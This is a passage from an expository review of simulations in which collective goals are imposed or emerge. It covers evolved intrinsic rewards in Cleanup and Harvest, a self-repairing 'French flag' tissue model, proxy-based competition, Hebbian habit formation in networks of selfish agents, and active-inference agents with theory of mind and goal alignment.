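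Alger and Weibull specify the fitness function and the chance of meeting one's own type, but selection chooses among all continuous preferences, so the partly moral disposition emerges. Designers can also give agents a similar preference directly. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024), learning agents receive a mixture of their actual payoff and the payoff they would expect from playing against themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues conjecture that selection might also favour goal alignment, the degree to which an agent gives up private targets for a shared one.

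### Inner rewards that evolve

Hughes and colleagues had to search for the amounts of envy and guilt that made learning agents cooperate over apples. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used evolution for this search in the same two games, Cleanup and Harvest. Agents from a population of 50 played in groups of five for 1,000 steps at a time. Each agent learned from the sum of its own score (apples collected minus any fines) and an inner reward, which a very small neural network computed from the recent scores of all five players.

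As they played, the agents learned how to act. Their inner rewards changed more slowly, as successful reward networks replaced unsuccessful ones and small random changes produced new variants. The researchers compared several arrangements.

| Inner reward | Partners | Score that decides which inner rewards spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random or similar | – | Nothing in Cleanup, about 400 apples in Harvest |
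| Each agent has its own | Random | The agent's own | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own | Similar | The agent's own | About as good as hand-tuned envy and guilt |
| All five share one | Random | The group's total | About as good as hand-tuned envy and guilt |

With separate rewards and random partners, r is effectively close to zero. A reward network that leads its agent to clean the river mostly benefits the other players, so selection favors networks that produce selfish behavior. Grouping similar agents raises r. Giving all five players the same inner reward raises it further, because no reward network can then gain at the expense of another in the same group, and selection acts only on differences between groups.

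With shared rewards, Wang and colleagues wrote the group's total score into the fitness function of the reward networks. They thus imposed the collective goal on the slow process of evolution, but still judged the agents' own behaviour by individual scores. With similar partners, the fitness function contained only individual scores, but the program that chose the partners needed a definition of cooperation. In Cleanup, the researchers measured cooperation by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, they measured it by how far an agent's score fell below the group's average, so an agent that was merely bad at picking apples would also have counted as cooperative.

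Evolution did produce the content of the inner rewards. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find one another's rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the evolved networks combined two opposing responses, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a guard against taking too many apples. This fits the earlier finding that guilt helped in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. But in both games the agents knew one another's scores exactly, which people and animals rarely do.

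### Cells that build a flag

A fitness function can also specify a collective goal in much more detail than a total score. In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) evolved simulated tissues whose cells had to arrange themselves into a blue, a white and a red stripe. Developmental biologists use this "French flag problem" to study how cells in an embryo come to differ according to their position.

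Each simulated cell needs energy to stay alive. It starts with 70 units and loses 0.8 at every step, plus another 0.25 whenever it changes colour. Its colour depends on how much of a signalling molecule it contains. Every cell in a tissue has the same neural network, which controls how much of this molecule the cell passes to its neighbours. The network can also send out molecules that raise or lower a level the researchers call stress. Evolution ran for 250 generations with a population of 350, and the fitness of a tissue was the percentage of its cells with the right colour.

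The tissue that Pio-Lopez and colleagues studied most closely started entirely blue and formed the flag in about 90 steps. Over 20 runs, an average of 94.4 per cent of the pattern was correct. At step 110 of one run, the researchers turned two columns of the red stripe white. The tissue restored the red stripe within 10 steps, though a few blue cells appeared in the white stripe, and by step 200 the pattern was 95.1 per cent correct. When they turned the whole red stripe white, the tissue died. Undisturbed tissues that ran for 1,000 steps, ten times longer than any had run during evolution, still averaged 87.7 per cent.

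The tissue thus meets the informal test for an as-if goal, because it compensates for an obstacle. Selection had favoured neither repair nor a long life, so those abilities were emergent, but the flag was not. Pio-Lopez and colleagues wrote it into the fitness function and gave each cell more energy the more closely its own stripe matched the target. One of the 11 inputs to each cell's neural network was the difference between the size of its cluster and the size of a stripe. The cells still received this feedback after the damage, which makes the repair less surprising.

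This is therefore a partial model of how cells that need only energy can come to help form a pattern far larger than themselves. In nature, selection would favor a body plan only if it helped the whole organism survive.

The evidence on stress is mixed. Holding the stress level at zero reduced the featured tissue's match to 67.3 per cent and killed the cells of its red stripe. But of the ten successful tissues compared, it was the only one that died without the stress signal, and three did better without it. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, which presents a related model, leaves the question of how real cells would sense and share stress to future experiments.

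The simulated tissues sometimes began to remodel themselves long after they had settled, which led the researchers to watch living flatworms for longer than usual. They followed 181 worms that had regenerated without a head after a drug treatment. With no further intervention, 22 per cent changed shape again at least four weeks after the original cut, and 61 per cent of those regained a normal form with one head. This supports the simulation's prediction of late remodelling but is not evidence about how the worms' body plan evolved.

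### Small changes that tilt selection

An outsider may be able to get a population to cooperate by slightly changing the conditions under which different behaviours compete, without giving its members orders or writing the group's score into a fitness function. This could be called an evolutionary nudge.

Suppose that groups A and B contain 65 and 35 cooperators instead of 80 and 20. The cooperators' share of the population then falls from 50 to 49.8 per cent in one generation. If two of A's defectors are first exchanged for two of B's cooperators, the share rises to 50.3 per cent instead. The exchange raises r from 0.09 to 0.116, above the threshold of 0.1, without changing how any of the 200 individuals behaves.

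A change this small matters only near a threshold, and somebody would have to keep making it, because defectors keep gaining inside both groups. Whoever makes it must also be able to tell cooperators from defectors. Wang and colleagues made a stronger intervention of the same type when they matched similar partners, since every agent remained free to clean the river or not. But they concede that agents in such games do not normally have access to honest signals of cooperativeness. If a signal brings better partners, selection will also favour agents that can fake it.

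Another possible nudge is to change the attitude of one well-connected individual, because hubs strongly affected the threshold for cooperation in Xiong and colleagues' scale-free network. In each case, competition between agents determines whether a behaviour spreads, but someone outside that competition has chosen which behaviour to favour. The goal is therefore still imposed, though with less control than in a system whose designer writes every reward.

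### When selection follows a proxy

Societies often set up competition to serve a stated goal but judge the competitors by something easier to measure. Universities want true and relevant research but count publications, and schools want students to gain knowledge but rely on test scores. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) calls such a measure a proxy and models a society in which selection acts on the proxy alone.

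The model usually has 100 agents. Each has a practice, a way of working learned from somebody else, which the model represents as a direction between a proxy axis and a goal axis. If γ is the angle between the axes, θ is the angle between the practice and the proxy axis, and e is the agent's effort, then

proxy score = e × cos(θ)

contribution to the goal = e × cos(γ − θ)

When γ is 45 degrees, an agent who puts an effort of 10 purely into the proxy scores 10 and contributes 7.1 to the goal. An agent who puts the same effort purely into the goal contributes 10 but scores only 7.1. At 90 degrees, pure proxy work contributes nothing to the goal, and at 135 degrees it sets the goal back by 7.1.

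In each round, agents adjust their effort by weighing its burden against the satisfaction of serving the goal and the advantage of scoring above a survival threshold. The intensity of competition, c, sets this threshold. When c = 0.9, only the top tenth of agents are safe. Agents below the threshold may lose their places to newcomers, who inherit a successful agent's practice with a small random change.

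If agents get no satisfaction from serving the goal, their practices shift towards the proxy, and fiercer competition speeds up the shift. This can happen without cheating. Braganza builds on a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which careless research methods spread because they produce more publications, even though no researcher changes methods in response to incentives.

Competition also helps by making agents work harder and tends to keep the talented ones in the system. With the axes 45 degrees apart, performance on the goal after 100 rounds is highest when competition (c) is about 0.6. Beyond that, many agents become discouraged and stop trying. At 90 degrees, proxy scores still peak at about 0.6, but performance on the goal is highest with much milder competition. An administrator who trusted the proxy would therefore make the competition too intense.

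When agents do get satisfaction from the goal, the drift stops before practices become fully proxy-oriented. Agents whose work barely serves the goal get little satisfaction, so they make less effort and tend to lose. After 10,000 rounds, practices settle at about the same point however intense the competition is, and agents serve the goal best when c is about 0.2. In this state, which Braganza calls lock-in, agents value the goal and know they serve it badly, but competition keeps them from serving it better.

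The most reliable way to limit the damage is to use a proxy with a smaller angle to the goal. A perfect proxy is often impossible. A journal, for example, cannot know before it accepts a study whether others will be able to replicate it. Bad measures also survive because the people who succeed by a proxy tend to decide what counts as success. Agents settle farther from the proxy when they are more attached to the goal, and also when they can choose how to work. When Braganza let agents adjust their practices as well as their effort, they settled roughly twice as far from the proxy. Milder competition only slows the drift, though this may leave time to improve the measure.

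Braganza builds the goal, the proxy and the agents' attachment to the goal into the model, and drift away from the goal emerges from competition among the agents. The attachment is equally strong in every agent and never changes, because newcomers inherit only a practice. The model therefore doesn't show whether competition would eventually eliminate agents who care about the goal. Losing them would remove one of the main limits on the drift.

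According to Braganza, companies have some protection that societies lack, because a company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go out of business. In terms of Price's equation, competition between companies can offset a decline within each one. A country's entire system of science or schooling rarely faces such competition. Even among companies, the market selects for profit, which is only a proxy for people's welfare.

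## Selfish agents that learn habits and improve the whole

Selection improves a group by replacing its members or the practices they copy. A group can also improve while keeping the same members, if each one slowly gets used to whatever arrangement it is in. In *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, Watson, Mills and Buckley (2011) simulated networks of agents that act only to increase their own utility, and found that such habits lead the agents to outcomes with higher total utility.

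### A network of partly conflicting wishes

Every agent in the model is in one of two states, +1 or −1, which might stand for two ways of voting or two goods to trade. The link between agents i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ from −1 to 1. If the weight is positive, both agents gain by being in the same state, and if it is negative, both gain by being in different states. Agent i's utility is

uᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ

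where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two agents' states and the sum runs over all the other agents. The agents take turns in random order, and each picks the state that gives it the higher utility. The group's score, U, is the sum of all the utilities.

An agent often cannot satisfy all its links. If one agent wants to match a second, the second wants to match a third, and the third wants to differ from the first, they cannot all get what they want. Because the links are symmetric, an agent that gains by switching raises U by twice its own gain. This makes the system a potential game, so selfish switching always ends in a Nash equilibrium. But a large network can have many equilibria, and the group stops at the first one it reaches.

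Suppose four friends each use one of two messaging apps. Dana and Eli message each other often, as do Finn and Grace, so these two links have a weight of 1. The other four links have a weight of 0.25. If all four friends use the same app, each has a utility of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and the total utility U is 6. If Dana and Eli use one app and Finn and Grace the other, each has a utility of 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, and U is 2. Nobody will switch apps alone, because their own utility would fall from 0.5 to −0.5. Dana and Eli would both gain by switching together, but the agents in this model move one at a time.

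### How the habits form

Watson and colleagues divide each link into a fixed part, which is the original weight, and a learned part, which starts at zero. The simulation then repeats four steps:

1. Every agent starts in a random state.
2. The agents switch one at a time, guided by the fixed and learned parts together, until nobody gains by switching.
3. Each agent changes each of its links by a small amount, r, in whichever direction raises its utility at that moment.
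4. The states become random again, but the learned parts stay.

The researchers calculate U from the fixed parts alone, so the agents cannot raise the score just by growing fonder of what they have.

In the third step, raising a link by r changes the agent's utility by r × sᵢ × sⱼ. A selfish agent therefore raises the link if the two agents are in the same state and lowers it if their states differ. The original weight does not affect this choice, so agents get used to an unsatisfying pairing as readily as to a satisfying one. The change benefits both agents, so they never disagree about it.

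Connections change in the same way under Hebb's rule, a simple account of learning in the brain in which neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. Watson and colleagues had previously added Hebb's rule to a Hopfield network, a standard model of memory made of two-state neurons. In the new paper, they showed that selfish agents would follow it without anyone telling them to.

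The learned part can be a real change, such as a closer friendship or a bigger trading relationship. In work by Adam Davies and others that Watson and colleagues summarise, it is instead a change in perception. Agents come to prefer whatever they are used to and sometimes make choices that lower their true utility.

### How a habit gets the friends out of the split

Suppose r is 0.1 for the four friends and no link can exceed 1, a limit the published simulations also impose. If the first three restarts end with everybody on the same app, the four weak links each rise from 0.25 to 0.55, while the strong links stay at 1. The next restart happens to put Dana and Eli on one app and Finn and Grace on the other.

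| Situation | Dana's utility, with habits | Dana's utility, original links | U, original links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends on each app | −0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Dana switches | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Eli follows | 2.1 | 1.5 | 6 |

Under the original links, Dana's switch lowers Dana's utility by 1 and also lowers the group's total. But Dana has got used to using the same app as Finn and Grace, so the switch now looks like a small improvement to Dana. Eli then benefits from switching too, and all four friends end up with three times the utility they had in the split.

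The friends could also have got used to the split. While the weak links are between −0.5 and 0.5, both outcomes are stable, and a random start is equally likely to lead to either. Each restart that ends in agreement raises the weak links by 0.1, and each that ends in a split lowers them by 0.1. The split stops being stable after three more agreements than splits, while agreement stops being stable only after eight more splits than agreements. The chance that the split is eliminated first is therefore 8/11, or about 73 per cent. Without habits, half of all restarts would continue to end in the split.

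### Results in larger networks

In larger networks, unlike in the group of four friends, better equilibria tend to attract more of the random starts. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2012) explain why in *Individual and Global Adaptation in Networks*. One agent's switch affects only its own links, a small share of the network's links, so U cannot rise very steeply. An equilibrium with a high U therefore tends to have a long slope leading up to it, with many starting points along the way. The group visits that equilibrium more often, gets more used to it, and then visits it more often still.

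The clearest results come from a network of 100 agents in 20 modules of five. Links within a module had a weight of 1, and all other links had a weight of 0.01. Agents in the same module always end up in the same state, but each module can settle in either of two states, so there are 2²⁰ (about a million) equilibria. Only the two in which all 100 agents are in the same state are optimal. Before any learning, 0.08 per cent of restarts reached an optimum, compared with 95.8 per cent after 150 restarts with r at 0.002.

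The gain in U is smaller than it may seem from these percentages. The links inside modules contribute 400 to U at each of the million equilibria, and the weak links add between −5 and 95. Habits helped the group coordinate the modules, the part of the problem that selfish switching had left unsolved.

The other network had 120 agents with about eight randomly placed links each, and each link was equally likely to have a weight of −1 or 1. After 500 restarts with habits, the most common outcome had a higher total than 99.56 per cent of the outcomes reached without habits. This network had no clear modules, so the improvement does not depend on them, although Watson and colleagues found a stronger effect in the modular network.

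### Reaching an outcome for the first time

In the modular network, the group first reached an optimum after an average of 76 restarts with habits, compared with 1,010 without. The habits must therefore have been pulling the group towards an optimum it had never reached, not just back to places it had already been.

This is possible because agents learn about pairs of modules, not whole outcomes. Suppose a restart ends with 14 modules in one state and six in the other. This is far from optimal, but 106 of the 190 pairs match, and the links within those pairs grow. The next restart may end with a different 14 modules in agreement. Over many restarts, any two modules match somewhat more often than not, so on average all the links grow, and together they favour an outcome in which all 20 modules agree.

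Engineers who use Hopfield networks as memories consider this effect a nuisance, because the network "recalls" patterns that nobody stored in it. In *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, Watson, Buckley and Mills (2009) argue that when the network is used to solve a problem, these false memories are reasonable predictions of where good solutions lie. A method that could recall only solutions it had already found would be little help in finding better ones.

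### Later tests

Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025) tested the method most thoroughly, in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*. They again used 100 agents in 20 modules, but made each link positive or negative at random, so the agents' preferences conflicted inside modules as well as between them. They tried 72 learning rates with 2,000 series of random starts, and let the group restart 1,000 times before, during and after learning.

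At the best learning rate, an outcome after learning had a 65.4 per cent chance of beating 99.9 per cent of the outcomes before learning, and a 99.6 per cent chance of beating 84.5 per cent of them. A more modest gain did not require an exact rate, since the chance of beating 84.5 per cent of the earlier outcomes stayed above 65 per cent over a range in which the fastest rate was more than 100 times the slowest. But the method does not guarantee the optimum, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot compete with the best specialised programs for this kind of problem.

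Other researchers have replaced the invented links with the real wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s nervous system. In *The distribution of inhibitory neurons in the C. elegans connectome facilitates self-optimization* (2020), the simulated neurons settled into states with less conflict after learning in both scenarios tested. *Unsupervised Learning Facilitates Neural Coordination Across the Functional Clusters* reports similar results for separate clusters of the worm's neurons, though one cluster only reached a level it had sometimes reached without learning. These tests show that the method works on links that nobody designed for it. They are not evidence that worms use the method, because it involves restarting all the neurons at random 1,000 times, which living worms do not do.

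The method has also spread to models of societies and ecosystems. *Can Government Be Self-Organized?* (Froese, Gershenson and Manzanilla, 2014) uses it to model how the ancient Mexican city of Teotihuacan might have governed itself collectively. Weber and colleagues mention a 2024 model of how countries come to drive on the same side of the road. According to *What can ecosystems learn?* (2015), natural selection on the relationships between species can have the same effect as habit, even though it acts only on individuals. The effect does not require life, since Watson and colleagues describe it in a set of particles joined by slightly plastic springs, which deform under stress and so form a memory of past stresses.

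### What the method needs

The group must be disturbed repeatedly, or its habits will only entrench the first equilibrium it reaches. In the simulations, a disturbance puts every agent into a random state at once, which is hard to imagine in a society. Watson and colleagues say that smaller shocks would also work as long as they lead the group to different equilibria. Migration could replace shocks if it exposes agents to different equilibria in different places. The published totals leave out what agents lose by being disturbed, because the researchers measure U only after the agents have settled again.

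Habits must form slowly, so that the agents visit many equilibria before their habits become strong. If r were 0.8 for the four friends, the outcome of a single restart would become permanent, and they would be as likely to end up split as in agreement. In the tests by Weber and colleagues, agents that learned much too fast did worse than agents that learned nothing, because they formed habits before reaching any equilibrium. Agents that learned much too slowly did no better than before.

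Links between agents can be asymmetric, as when a predator gains from meeting its prey and the prey loses. With such links, a selfish switch can lower the total benefit, and the agents may chase each other in circles without settling. Habits partly reduce this problem because the learned part of a link changes equally for both agents and can eventually outweigh the original conflict. Weber and colleagues say the method also works with asymmetric links, citing *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018). But Watson and colleagues only conjecture that, with these links, better equilibria still attract more starting points on average.

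Habits can lead selfish agents to the collective optimum only if it is an equilibrium, because agents can only get used to outcomes at which they settle. In the public goods game, the only equilibrium is for everyone to keep their tokens, so habits would not bring about full contribution. Watson and colleagues make the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, but they object to treating that game as the standard case. People's interests often conflict only in part, and a group can then have several equilibria, some much better than others. Habits can help with such problems, including the one facing the two colleagues with the old filing system, but they do not remove a social dilemma.

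*Structure to learn from.* Good equilibria have to share features with the mediocre ones that the group visits first. They usually do when U is a sum over many pairs of agents, because an outcome that satisfies most of the links has many pairs in common with one that satisfies nearly all of them. If the payoff depended on all 100 agents matching a secret combination exactly, near misses would be worth nothing and the agents could not learn from them. The links must also be able to change by degrees. A link that can only be "friend" or "not friend" cannot record that two people agreed on 60 per cent of past occasions, although many such links together might.

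### Is the group adapting, or only its members?

Watson and colleagues separate the agents' fast choices from the slow changes in their links. The agents always choose selfishly, but their choices produce a higher total under some sets of links than under others, and over time the agents move from a worse set to a better one. This is the authors' reply to an objection they raise themselves, that it may seem pointless to say the group as a whole has adapted if selfishness explains everything the agents do.

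They also stress that no agent knows U or receives any reward for raising it. Agents change their links "purely for immediate individual benefit", and nobody measures U and reports it to them. By contrast, somebody has to calculate Wolpert and Tumer's difference utility from the group's score. After learning, the group also passes the informal test for an as-if goal more convincingly, since it reaches nearly the same outcome wherever it starts.

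The group's ability to reach its optimum emerges, but the optimum itself was there before the first restart, because the original links determine which outcome has the highest U. Watson writes in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* that the initial weights "encode the objective function". If Finn and Grace had originally preferred to use a different app from Dana and Eli, the same habits would have tended to keep the two pairs on different apps, and under those preferences that would have been the better outcome. The modeller also chose symmetric links, which ensure that an agent guided by them alone never lowers the total by pursuing its own gain. This is therefore only a partial model of how collective goals emerge, because the habits help selfish agents serve a goal that their original payoffs had already set.

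## A model with a fixed shared target and competing private targets

The collective goal is much easier to identify in Kaufmann and colleagues' 2021 model than in Watson and colleagues' networks, because the modellers choose one cell on a ring as the shared target before the agents start to move. Each of the two agents also has a private target elsewhere on the ring, which it values as much as the shared one. Kaufmann and colleagues study which abilities lead both agents to the shared target.

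### Active inference and free energy

The agents follow active inference, a theory of perception and action from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The modeller represents an agent's beliefs and preferences as probabilities, rather than giving it a reward to maximise. An agent that prefers to be in a certain cell gives that cell a high probability in its desired distribution. It then tries to narrow the gap between the situation it prefers and the one it senses. *Applying the Free Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems* (Badcock, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) informally describes free energy as a score for this gap. Its example is a fish, which stays alive by avoiding being out of water.

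An agent can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs or by changing the world. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley, 2015) describes an agent that tries to move its arm and finds that something restricts it. The agent may simultaneously revise its belief about how far the arm can go, intend a smaller movement and move the arm less.

When an agent chooses an action, the part of free energy that matters is

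gap = Σ q(x) × ln[q(x) / p(x)]

where q(x) is the desired probability of being in cell x, p(x) is the probability that the agent predicts for that cell after the action, and the sum runs over all cells. The gap is zero if the two distributions are the same. Suppose that a ring has only three cells, and an agent's desired probabilities are 90 per cent for cell 1 and 5 per cent for each of the others. The agent is 80 per cent sure that it is in cell 2.

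| Action | Predicted probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the previous cell | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.04 |
| Stay | 10%, 80%, 10% | 1.80 |
| Move to the next cell | 10%, 10%, 80% | 1.80 |

The agent moves back one cell because this brings its predicted position closest to the desired one. It then revises its beliefs to fit its latest sensory signal, which also lowers free energy.

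### Two agents and three targets

McGregor and colleagues put a single agent on a ring where a chemical is strongest in one cell, and "arbitrarily" gave the agent a desire to reach a particular spot. Kaufmann and colleagues added a second agent. Their ring has 60 cells, and at each step an agent can stay put or move one cell in either direction. Each agent has a binary sensor that fires more often near the source of the chemical, which represents food.

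One agent is strong, with a perceptiveness of 0.99, and the other is weak, with a perceptiveness of 0.05. Perceptiveness is the highest chance that an agent's sensor will fire. At the source, the strong agent detects the chemical almost every time, and the weak agent only about once in 20 steps. Neither agent knows which cell it is in, so each has to work this out as it moves.

Both agents want to reach the shared target, and each also has a private target that it wants just as much. In the published results, the shared target is in cell 30, the strong agent's private target is in cell 15 and the weak agent's is in cell 45. The modellers moved the shared target between runs but kept the distances between targets the same.

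Kaufmann and colleagues then varied two abilities that researchers consider important in human groups. The first is theory of mind, an agent's ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or will do. They cite an analysis of 1,356 groups in which a closely related skill, social perceptiveness, strongly predicted a group's score on a test of collective intelligence. The second is goal alignment, which means giving up private targets for a shared one.

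### Using a partner as a landmark

An agent with theory of mind can work out its own position from its partner's behaviour. It knows the partner's targets, exactly how far away the partner is, and which way the partner last moved. It assumes that a partner on a target will stay there 90 per cent of the time, and that a partner elsewhere tends to move towards cells it prefers.

Suppose the strong agent has stopped, and the weak agent sees that it is itself 10 cells further round the ring. The strong agent has probably reached one of its targets, in cell 15 or cell 30, so the weak agent is probably in cell 25 or cell 40. This narrows down the weak agent's position far more than its own poor sensor could, but the agent still doesn't know which of the two cells it is in.

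A weight between 0 and 1 controls how much an agent relies on this inference. Kaufmann and colleagues set it at 0.20 for the weak agent, which multiplies each inferred probability by 0.20 and spreads the remaining 0.80 evenly over the 60 cells. If its partner's behaviour pointed to a single cell, that cell would get 0.20 + 0.80/60 = 0.213, and every other cell would get 0.013. The weak agent would then treat the indicated cell as 16 times as likely as any other, before taking its own sensor into account. The strong agent's weight is 0, so it ignores its partner, which is sensible because the weak agent wanders almost at random for most of a run.

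These agents know from the start what their partner wants, which people have to guess. The model's theory of mind is therefore limited to working out where the partner is and what it will do next.

Kaufmann and colleagues warn that too much theory of mind can do harm, because an agent that relies heavily on an overconfident partner may follow it to the wrong place. How much weight an agent should give its partner also depends on how well the agent can perceive things for itself. They cite research on basketball in which novice teams paid more attention to their own teammates and expert teams paid more attention to the game. Their equations imply that too much weight is harmful, but their published results do not demonstrate it, since the pattern of results was similar when they raised the weak agent's weight from 0.20 to 0.5.

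### The goal alignment formula

An agent's desires have a shared part and a private part, each of which gives every cell a number from −10 to 0. The agent combines them as follows:

desire = shared part + (1 − γ) × private part

Here γ is the degree of goal alignment, from 0 to 1. The agent converts the cells' numbers into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and scaling the results so they add up to 1.

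The effect of γ is easiest to see if each target is a peak one cell wide and 10 deep. The shared part is then 0 at the shared target and −10 everywhere else, and the private part is 0 at the private target and −10 everywhere else. The combined numbers are

shared target: 0 + (1 − γ) × (−10) = −10 + 10γ

private target: −10 + (1 − γ) × 0 = −10

The private target's number is lower by 10γ, so its weight relative to the shared target is e to the power of −10γ.

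| Goal alignment (γ) | Number at the shared target | Number at the private target | Private target's relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −9 | −10 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −10 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | 0.00005 |

When γ is 0, the agent has an equal preference for both targets. When γ is 1, every cell except the shared target has the value −10, so the agent has no more preference for its private target than for any other empty cell. Most of the change happens at low values of γ. At 0.1, the agent's preference for the shared target is already almost three times as strong as its preference for the private one, and at 0.5 it is about 150 times as strong. Broader peaks would give different figures.

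The published text gives γ = 0 both for agents equally interested in all their targets and for agents interested only in the shared one. The second value is a misprint, and the formula and the table of settings show that it should be 1. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated only these two extremes, so their results do not show how partly aligned agents would behave.

Alignment also changes what an agent expects of its partner, because the same formula applies to the partner's targets. In the earlier example, the weak agent no longer considers that the strong agent might have stopped in cell 15. It therefore infers that the strong agent is in cell 30 and that it is itself in cell 40. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that this may seem artificial and requires a "leap of faith", since an agent changes its expectations of its partner without evidence that the partner has changed.

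### What each ability does

Combining the two abilities gives four conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues ran each condition 180 times, three times from each of the 60 starting cells, and scored the results in two ways. An agent's own score depends on how quickly and closely it approaches the nearest of its targets, whether shared or private. The system's score is a free energy for many copies of the pair, each on its own ring. It depends only on how close the agents are to the food source, where the shared target lies.

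The system's score penalizes each agent in proportion to the square of its distance from the food. An agent resting at its private target, 15 cells from the food, adds nine times as much to the penalty as a lost agent 5 cells away.

| Abilities | Weak agent | System's score | Targets pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slow and inaccurate | Poor | Shared and private about equally |
| Theory of mind only | Faster | No apparent improvement | Shared and private about equally |
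| Goal alignment only | Slower than with theory of mind only | Better | Mostly shared |
| Both | Clearly improved | Best | Shared |

Theory of mind alone helps the weak agent but not the system. By watching its partner, the weak agent narrows its position down to two likely places, so its final beliefs have two sharp peaks. It reaches a target sooner, but that target is as likely to be its private one as the shared one.

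Goal alignment alone benefits the system as a whole. Both agents now head for the food, but the weak agent still has only its poor sensor to guide it and takes longer to reach a target than it did with theory of mind.

The two abilities work well together because alignment makes the partner's behaviour easier to interpret. The strong agent now has only one place to go, so its behaviour points the weak agent to a single target. In one typical run, the strong agent worked out where it was after 25 to 50 steps and went straight to the shared target. The weak agent wandered until about step 150, when it made sense of its partner's behaviour and began to close in on the same cell.

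Kaufmann and colleagues were surprised that, with both abilities, the weak agent ended up with more sharply focused beliefs than the strong one, despite having a much worse sensor. Their best guess is that this is an artefact that arises because the strong agent spends most of its time near the target and the weak agent grows more confident each time it draws on the same evidence. The result could be an early sign of the overconfidence they warn about, although here the beliefs were correct.

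### Where the alignment comes from

Kaufmann and colleagues write in their abstract that alignment emerges from the agents' own interactions, "rather than being imposed exogenously" (from outside) by incentives or by built-in expectations about the group. Later in the paper, they "assume agents' shared goals are assigned exogenously". They also set γ by hand and describe the aligned conditions as ones in which the model "enforces the pursuit of a common goal".

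The modellers thus supplied the shared target, the private targets and how strongly the agents prefer each one. They also supplied the agents' disposition to give up private targets, and the score that counts doing so as success. The agents worked out where they were, one learned from the other's movements, and they reached the shared target without anyone directing their steps. Because the goal itself was imposed, this is a partial model of collective goals emerging from the bottom up.

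Kaufmann and colleagues call their model "bottom-up" because it contains no outside constraints or incentives that make agents behave in a specific way. No agent knows the system's score or receives anything for improving it, unlike agents with the difference utilities that Wolpert and Tumer designed. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast this with earlier models of active inference in groups. In some of those, each cell of a simulated body starts with an expectation about its role in the whole. In others, an agent's surroundings consist only of other agents, so it can hardly avoid synchronising with them. They argue that agents in such models are following the designer's instructions, whereas agents would probably develop the two abilities in their own model anyway if they had to live among others like themselves.

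This defence is fair for the agents' individual steps, but a γ of 1 is also a designer's instruction, and the improvement in the system's score depends on it. Agents with theory of mind but no such instruction went to their private targets about half the time. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the pairs in this model as "designed to form collectives", which seems accurate.

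Kaufmann and colleagues seem to have become more careful about their claims as they revised the paper. Their preprint, posted in April 2021, does not include the statement that shared goals come from outside. It also describes the results as "establishing" a causal link between individual and collective behaviour, whereas in the version published in June the results only "suggest" one.

In the added passage, the authors also conjecture that shared goals would emerge from the agents' interaction with their social environment over the "long run", and leave this to future work. They imagine a larger model in which selection or learning sets the agents' degrees of theory of mind and goal alignment. A complete run would be one step in the life of the whole system, which would then act on its surroundings, for example by changing where the food is.

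The measure that selection uses determines what such a model could explain. If agents with high alignment spread because they improve the system's score, that score contains the goal, just as the fitness function contained the flag in Pio-Lopez and colleagues' simulated tissues. If agents spread because they reach their own targets, the outcome is less clear. Averaged over all 60 starting cells, the nearer of the strong agent's two targets is 9.4 cells away, while the shared target is 15 cells away. Alignment therefore lengthens the journey of an agent that can find its own way. A weak agent with theory of mind gains from alignment, so selection might increase alignment in weak agents of this kind and reduce it in strong ones. In either case, a new shared target could emerge only if the model also allowed the targets to change.

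In a later talk given with colleagues, Rafael Kaufmann called the paper's modelling "pretty outdated" and described the work as exploratory, to be taken "with a grain of salt", but still thought the results held. The talk also presents the paper as opening possible routes to alignment that arises from within, a weaker and more defensible claim than the one in the abstract.

### Private targets without a social dilemma

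The private targets can draw agents away from the shared one, but they don't put the agents in competition with each other. If both agents go to their private targets, each gets what it wants without taking anything from its partner. In the public goods game, by contrast, a player who keeps all 10 tokens costs each of the others 4. A partner's private target can hurt an agent only by giving the partner a second possible destination, which makes it harder to tell where the partner is going.

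The model therefore does not contain a social dilemma. When both agents choose their private targets, neither is worse off by its own measure. Only the system's score, which the modellers defined, is lower.

The model also leaves out the possibility of cheating. Kaufmann and colleagues treat alignment as a property of the pair, so both partners always have the same γ, and neither can take advantage of the other's willingness to give up a private target. Their results therefore show that alignment is useful once both agents have it, but they are not evidence that it would last among agents who could gain by abandoning it. Kaufmann has since worked on problems where cheating matters, including overharvesting in fisheries.

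### Moving groups with no assigned destination

Later work on active inference includes groups with no shared target, which are better places to look for an emergent goal. In *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2024) simulated animals that move together like a school of fish. Each agent tracks the average distance to its neighbours in four sectors of its field of view, and expects that distance to settle at a fixed value. It turns towards its neighbours when they are further away than expected, and away from them when they are too close.

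Depending on the settings, groups of 50 agents travelled in one direction, circled a common centre or moved in disorder. Agents that put more trust in their senses tended to circle, but groups were likely to break apart if this trust was very high or very low. No agent had a rule for matching its neighbours' direction.

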